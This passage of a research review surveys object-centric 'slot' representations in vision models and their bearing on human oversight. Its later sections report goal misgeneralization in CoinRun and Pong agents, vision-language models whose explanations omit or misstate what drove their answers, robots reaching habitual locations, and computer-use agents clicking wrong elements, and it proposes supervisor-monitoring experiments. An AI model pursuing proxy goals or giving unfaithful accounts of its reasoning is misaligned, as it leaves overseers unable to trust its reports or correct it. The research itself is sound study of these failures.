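| Unusual textures and backgrounds (OOD-CV) | 51.0 | 56.7 | 58.4 |
| General questions about photographs (GQA) | 40.3 | 56.3 | 61.8 |
| Choosing the right caption (SugarCrepe) | 53.3 | 78.2 | 88.1 |
| Misleading pairs of images (NaturalBench) | 0.5 | 6.2 | 9.9 |

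Seven slots worked almost as well as 196 patches for detecting objects, but much worse on SugarCrepe, which tests whether a model can tell a correct caption from a wrong one that may, for example, swap the attributes of two objects. Slots are supposed to make this kind of compositional task easier.

Slots with cleaner masks weren't always more useful. FT-DINOSAUR produced better masks than DINOSAURv2 on COCO (an mBO of 36.1, compared with 28.4) but scored lower on a standard set of questions (61.0%, compared with 63.8%). Singh and colleagues suggest that adjusting the encoder on a relatively small set of photographs damaged what it had already learned.

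Singh and colleagues considered slots competitive given how few there were. Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Slots*, tested whether having more of them would close the gap. They also replaced each slot with the average of DINOv2's patch embeddings inside the slot's mask. This keeps the division into objects but discards what the slot itself had encoded. The table shows results with the language model Vicuna-7B:

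| Input to the language model | MME (points) | POPE (%) | CV-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DINOv2 patches | 1660.7 | 86.8 | 59.2 |
| DINOSAURv2, 7 slots | 1509.6 | 82.6 | 56.5 |
| DINOSAURv2 masks, 7 averages | 1536.8 | 82.4 | 56.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, 7 slots | 1436.5 | 82.3 | 55.5 |
| FT-DINOSAUR masks, 7 averages | 1614.3 | 83.0 | 58.5 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, 144 slots | 1452.5 | 83.2 | 56.9 |
| FT-DINOSAUR masks, 144 averages | 1600.2 | 84.1 | 58.7 |

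Increasing the number of slots from 7 to 144 barely helped. The averages are more informative because they separate mask quality from slot quality. When both models used averages, FT-DINOSAUR's better masks gave higher scores than DINOSAURv2's, so a better division into objects did help. Simple averages also scored higher than the learned slots when both used FT-DINOSAUR's masks.

Dey and colleagues conclude that encoding an image into slots loses information. Their comparison supports this less clearly for DINOSAURv2, whose slots did about as well as averages from the original DINOv2. DINOSAURv2 leaves its encoder unchanged, while FT-DINOSAUR adjusts its copy, so much of FT-DINOSAUR's loss could come from the adjustment that Singh and colleagues suspected.

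Using all the patches still gave the best result on every test in the table. The gap was wider on RefCOCO, where a model has to locate an object from a description, with patches scoring 67.4 and the best slots 45.1. A few vectors may encode what is in a picture without preserving exactly where everything is.

Dey and colleagues also tried using objects to filter the input instead of compressing it. For each question, they used a detector to locate the objects mentioned and blacked out the rest of the image. Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 78.7% to 81.9% on POPE and from 79.3% to 80.2% on CV-Bench. Most of the gain remained when the encoder processed the full image and they replaced only the background embeddings before passing the embeddings to the language model. This suggests that the background interferes mainly with the language model rather than the encoder.

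The result on POPE should be read with caution because the questions ask whether an object is present. If the detector finds no such object, the model may receive a black image, which suggests that the answer is no. This objection applies less to the smaller gain on CV-Bench.

### Slots for planning

Generalization also matters for systems that act. A world model predicts how a scene will change after each possible action, and a planner uses these predictions to choose an action. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tested a slot-based world model in PushT, a game in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target.

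One study measured how often a planner succeeded with slots taken from different stages of training. The success rate correlated strongly with foreground ARI (0.96) and mBO (0.94), and levelled off once the slots separated the objects well. Slots from later stages may also have been better in other ways, such as encoding position more precisely, so the correlation doesn't show that separation alone produced the improvement.

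Clean slots are useful but not essential in this game. The best slots gave a success rate of 84.7%. Slots from an older network, VideoSAUR, split objects and mixed them with the background, giving a rate of 74.7%. Adding the agent's own position data and training to predict hidden slots raised the VideoSAUR version's rate to 85.3%.

The researchers then changed the scenes without retraining the models. When objects changed in appearance, the slot-based model kept the highest success rate. DINO-WM, which predicts DINOv2's patch embeddings and has no slots, came close. LeWM, which learned its own encoder from the game, did far worse. Both robust models used a pretrained encoder, which Nazirjonov and colleagues consider the main source of their robustness. But LeWM also compresses each frame into a single vector, which may explain part of the difference. The slot model's small lead over DINO-WM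 may come from its newer encoder, DINOv3, rather than from its slots.

Every model failed when the objects changed shape. A block with a new shape moves differently when pushed, so a model can separate it perfectly from its surroundings and still fail to predict where it will go.

### Built-in structure and varied experience

The best argument for building object representations into networks is that no collection of images can cover every combination of objects and properties. Uselis and colleagues found that most adjective-noun pairs, such as "melted apple", appear rarely or never in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. They also trained networks from scratch on images of single objects with only a few combinations of features. Accuracy on new combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones, even with four times as many images of the familiar combinations.

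The same experiments provide the best argument for learning at scale. When the training images covered more than three quarters of the combinations, ordinary networks scored above 90% on the remaining ones in most datasets. Their embeddings were also close to the sum of separate feature vectors that the proof requires. The researchers chose the best version of each network by its test score, so these figures are optimistic. But they show that a network without slots can learn the necessary structure from varied examples. CLIP and DINOv2 have already learned part of this structure. From two combinations per value, at least one of the two models could identify some features, such as colour or orientation, with over 90% accuracy.

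Many of the comparisons can't resolve the dispute because they don't separate the effect of object representations from the effect of large-scale training. OCCAM's success supports dividing images into objects, but HQES, the model that divides them, was trained on a large set of human-labeled examples. DINOSAURv2 likewise combines built-in slots with DINOv2's large-scale pretraining.

The network that received a perfect list of objects failed on new combinations. This result is more informative because the failures can't be explained by the system not finding the objects. It shows that some kinds of generalization require varied experience. Kapl and colleagues found the same with learned representations. About 16,000 images containing 80% of the possible objects were nearly always at least as useful as 40,000 images containing half as many kinds of objects.

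Brady and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that built-in structure helps on its own, because they improved generalization without adding any images to the dataset. They designed the decoder so that each pixel tends to depend on only one slot. They used it to render new combinations of familiar slots and trained the encoder on the results, much as Wiedemer and colleagues had done. They also adjusted the slots for each new image until the decoder's output matched it.

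Training on images generated by the decoder made networks considerably better at recognizing animals against new backgrounds, and adjusting the slots helped further. This was true of every encoder Brady and colleagues tried, including pretrained ones, so the structure provided a benefit that pretraining had not. For new combinations of animal and texture, they could not use the first method because a single slot held both the animal and its texture, but adjusting the slots still helped. Larger-scale pretraining also improved accuracy without either method, especially on new backgrounds. All of these scenes were rendered and contained only one or two animals, and the researchers describe extending the approach to harder settings as an open problem.

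## What object parsing means for human oversight

A perfect list of objects might make a model easier to supervise, even though it didn't guarantee correct answers about new combinations. People give instructions and check results in terms of objects, such as a coin or a "Delete" button. If a model divides its input differently, its explanation may name things it didn't use, it may learn a goal that only happens to coincide with the intended object, or it may act on the wrong item. Experiments have produced all three failures, but it is harder to show that the way models pick out objects causes them.

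### Objects in explanations

Researchers can test a model's explanation by changing the picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses 5,307 pairs of images, with one object removed from one image in each pair by an editing program. Eight open vision-language models answered a question about both versions and explained their answers. If removing a backpack changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the backpack. When removing an object did change the answer, their explanations mentioned it between 34% and 59% of the time, depending on the model and the task.

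Models also mentioned objects whose removal made no difference. The study's counts give these rates for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B:

| Task and order | Object mentioned when the answer changed (%) | Object mentioned when it didn't (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs, answer first | 58 | 26 |
| Questions about photographs, explanation first | 52 | 30 |
| Judging whether a sentence fits a photograph, answer first | 57 | 32 |
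| Judging whether a sentence fits a photograph, explanation first | 47 | 35 |

The explanations contain some information about what mattered, but less when the model writes them before answering. A supervisor would read this kind of pre-answer text to follow a model's reasoning.

These rates probably make the explanations look somewhat worse than they are. An object can matter without changing the answer if the picture contains other evidence for that answer. The editing program also altered the images in other ways. When it redrew 500 of them without removing anything, Qwen3.5-9B changed 8.0% of its answers in the last condition, compared with 13.8% after a removal. More than half of the changes in that condition may have had nothing to do with the missing object. If the model mentioned the object in 35% of those unrelated changes, the rate for the remaining changes would be about 64% instead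 of 47%.

Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, altered the things in an image that were cited in a model's explanation and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. This is a more direct test of whether explanations include things the model didn't use. In questions about everyday photographs, driving and 3D scenes, the models often gave responses that didn't fit the altered image.

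Neither experiment shows how the models divided the picture. A model could pick out the backpack perfectly, use it to reach an answer, and leave it out of the explanation.

### Goals that attach to the wrong thing

The best-known experiments on misdirected goals use CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn reward. An agent started at the left of each level, avoided enemies and obstacles, and earned reward only by reaching a coin. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put the coin in random places in the test levels, the agents still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its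 skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding hazards.

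More varied training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. In a maze game, however, agents trained to find cheese near one corner kept relying on its location until the training area was quite large. These changes broke the link between the reward and a place but did not give the agents a new way to pick out objects.

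A goal can also attach to one feature of an object. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem, in 89% of the cases that counted. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger test. They trained 108 agents to pursue one coloured shape, or two in succession, and then offered them 276 pairs of objects. To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled its choices as

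P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the rest. Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of the earlier result, and the agents were still drawn to features of the first goal after training on the second. Their preferences were stable, but were for features that the intended object shared with others. Training that only rewards a yellow line doesn't show whether the goal is yellow objects or lines, so a person with the same experience would also have to guess.

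An agent given a correct list of objects can still rely on the wrong one. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that receive the position and other properties of each object in an Atari game and choose actions with a decision tree that people can read. In Pong, the tree showed that the agent largely ignored the ball and followed the opponent's paddle, whose vertical position almost perfectly matches the ball's. When the researchers hid the opponent, both these agents and ordinary ones that learn from pixels fell to the level of random play.

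The list of objects made the mistake easy to find and fix. Importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence a decision, had highlighted the ball and both paddles for the pixel-based agents, so those agents seemed to be playing sensibly. With the object-based agents, the researchers could read the actual rule and delete the opponent from the list. The resulting agents could play with the opponent visible or hidden.

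*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, including object-based ones, on altered versions of 15 games. People did better on 13 of the altered games than on the originals. Object-based agents handled colour changes well, but their scores fell sharply in most games where the experimenters changed how the game worked.

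### A robot that finds the object but doesn't reach it

Robots controlled by much larger networks make a mistake like the one in CoinRun. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another one in simulated scenes. Five models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

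Yet π0.5 had apparently found the object. When the experimenters moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the bottle's name to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. The instruction can influence the arm through the image patches or directly. By a stricter count, π0.5 reached the moved object 29 times out of 200 with both routes open, 64 times with the direct route blocked, and never with the image route blocked. When the object was in its usual place, blocking the direct route hardly mattered, and the arm reached it in 199 of 200 attempts.

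Zhang and colleagues used these measurements to correct the movement:

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

In this formula, v is the model's prediction at each step as it generates a movement, v_g is the part that comes through the image, and v_d is the part that comes directly from the instruction. The constants a and b set how strongly to boost v_g and suppress v_d. On a set of tasks with moved objects, the share of attempts that reached the object rose from 22.0% to 52.6% without further training.

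This is good causal evidence that a model can locate the right object and still act on a habit. A supervisor who checked only the attention from the bottle's name would have been wrongly reassured, as with the importance maps in Pong.

### Clicks on the wrong element

A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and chooses where to click. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) collected 161,640 clicks from ten open models on five datasets and examined the misses. Between 74% and 88% of the misses landed on another interface element rather than the background. Random clicks on the same screens would hit an element only about 23% to 39% of the time. An agent that clicks "Pay now" when asked to review an invoice does more harm than one that clicks on empty space, but the usual accuracy score counts both as the same error.

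The models often made the same mistake. In 55% to 79% of the cases where at least two models missed a target, two or more of them picked the same wrong element. The most common misses were on elements well away from the target, so poor aim is unlikely to be the main cause. The models seem to have picked out whole elements but chosen the wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to prefer the correct element over the wrong ones that models tend to choose. They also added a step that enlarges promising regions and compares several possible clicks. These are the results on screenshots of professional software, as percentages of all clicks:

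| Version | Correct | Wrong element | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.7 | 33.8 | 11.5 |
| Trained on wrong elements | 66.0 | 30.3 | 3.7 |
| With enlarged regions as well | 72.4 | 25.9 | 1.8 |

Training raised accuracy by 11 points, but clicks on wrong elements fell by less than 4. Most of the improvement came from fewer clicks on the background, so clicks on wrong elements, which are more dangerous, made up a larger share of the remaining errors. The study tested small models and doesn't measure how often the best current systems make such errors.

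In longer tasks, an agent may notice its mistake. *MatToolBench* (2026) reports that an agent using materials-science software misplaced at least one click in about 30% of the runs researchers inspected. The agent recovered in half of those runs. In one of the others, it kept clicking the wrong toolbar icons until it had opened 19 data grids and run out of steps.

A model can perceive the screen correctly and still click in the wrong place. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) describes a model that correctly described the location of the "Notifications" option and then gave coordinates for a different spot. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces other errors to the software between the model and the screen. One tool always reported a screen size of 1920 by 1080 pixels to the model, whatever the real size.

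### Training on human similarity judgements

If differences from human perception contribute to these problems, bringing models closer to people might help. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, started from a task in which people see three images and pick the odd one out. They adjusted the embeddings x of a large vision model with a learned transformation,

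x′ = Wx + b

so that similarities between the new embeddings predicted people's choices. This adjusted model then judged many more sets of three photographs, and the researchers trained other vision models to reproduce its judgements.

The original models' choices matched the majority of people's 36% to 57% of the time on comparisons between very different kinds of things. After training, they matched 66% to 69% of the time, while one person's choices matched the majority of the others' about 62% of the time. The trained models also did better on unfamiliar images. Their accuracy with only one labelled example per category improved in 32 of 40 comparisons with the original models. On a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

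These experiments compare whole images, so they don't test whether the models became better at separating objects or tracking their features. The training mostly moves pictures of the same kind of thing closer together, which doesn't help a model tell two parked cars apart. In the two-dot study, copying a summary of the whole image didn't make a network's grouping more human-like, so training on similarity between whole images may not change the grouping within each image much either. Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that human judgements contain flaws that a model doesn't need to copy.

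### Supervising a model that divides scenes differently

A supervisor may not need a model to divide scenes as people do, especially if its answers are easy to check. A model that divides scenes differently can be just as accurate. The vision network VARC, for example, matched the average person's score on ARC puzzles without receiving a list of objects.

A separate program can also identify the objects on the screen. Zhang and colleagues used a detector called OmniParser-v2 to identify which element each click had hit. A similar program could run before the agent acts and show the supervisor the label of the element it is about to click. The supervisor could then catch a mistaken click on "Pay now", whatever error inside the model had caused it.

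Such a check depends on its detector, which may also divide the screen in an unhelpful way. Wrong information from outside can cause new errors. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), supplying a target from outside corrected robots that had chosen the wrong object, but a wrong target sent them to the wrong place. A detector also can't show which objects in the scene the model used. It would have found the coin in every CoinRun level, but someone had to move the coin to learn that the agent was ignoring it.

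A model can learn to describe objects as people do without processing them as people do. This makes its reports easier to read, but they are weak evidence of what the model did. Similarly, a model that produces a correct grid in ConceptARC may have used an unintended rule.

### Testing whether human-like grouping helps supervisors

Experiments have established the three failures, at least for particular models, but the claim that human-like object grouping would help people prevent or catch them is still only an argument. In Pong and in the robot study, better grouping would probably not have been enough, because the agents already had access to the relevant objects. Wrong clicks are a more promising test of this claim, since a model may group an icon with the wrong label or a button with the wrong row.

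Researchers could start with two copies of one open computer-use model. They would train the first so that its patch similarities matched people's judgements of which parts of a screen belong together. They would train the second on the same screenshots for the same length of time, but to keep its original similarities. A same-object probe could check that the grouping had changed only in the first copy, but showing that the model used the grouping would require an intervention like the one that changed figure and ground in BEiT.

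Supervisors would then see each planned action in words, with a highlight over the region that the model groups with its target, and decide whether to allow the click. Half of the supervisors would also see an outside detector's label for the element under the click. The researchers would compare tasks on which the two copies were equally accurate and measure how many wrong and how many correct clicks the supervisors blocked. They would need about 350 wrong clicks per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of wrong clicks blocked, at the usual 5% significance level.

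If supervisors caught more of the first copy's errors, human-like grouping would measurably help oversight. If the advantage disappeared once they saw the detector's label, an outside tool could provide the same benefit without changing the model.
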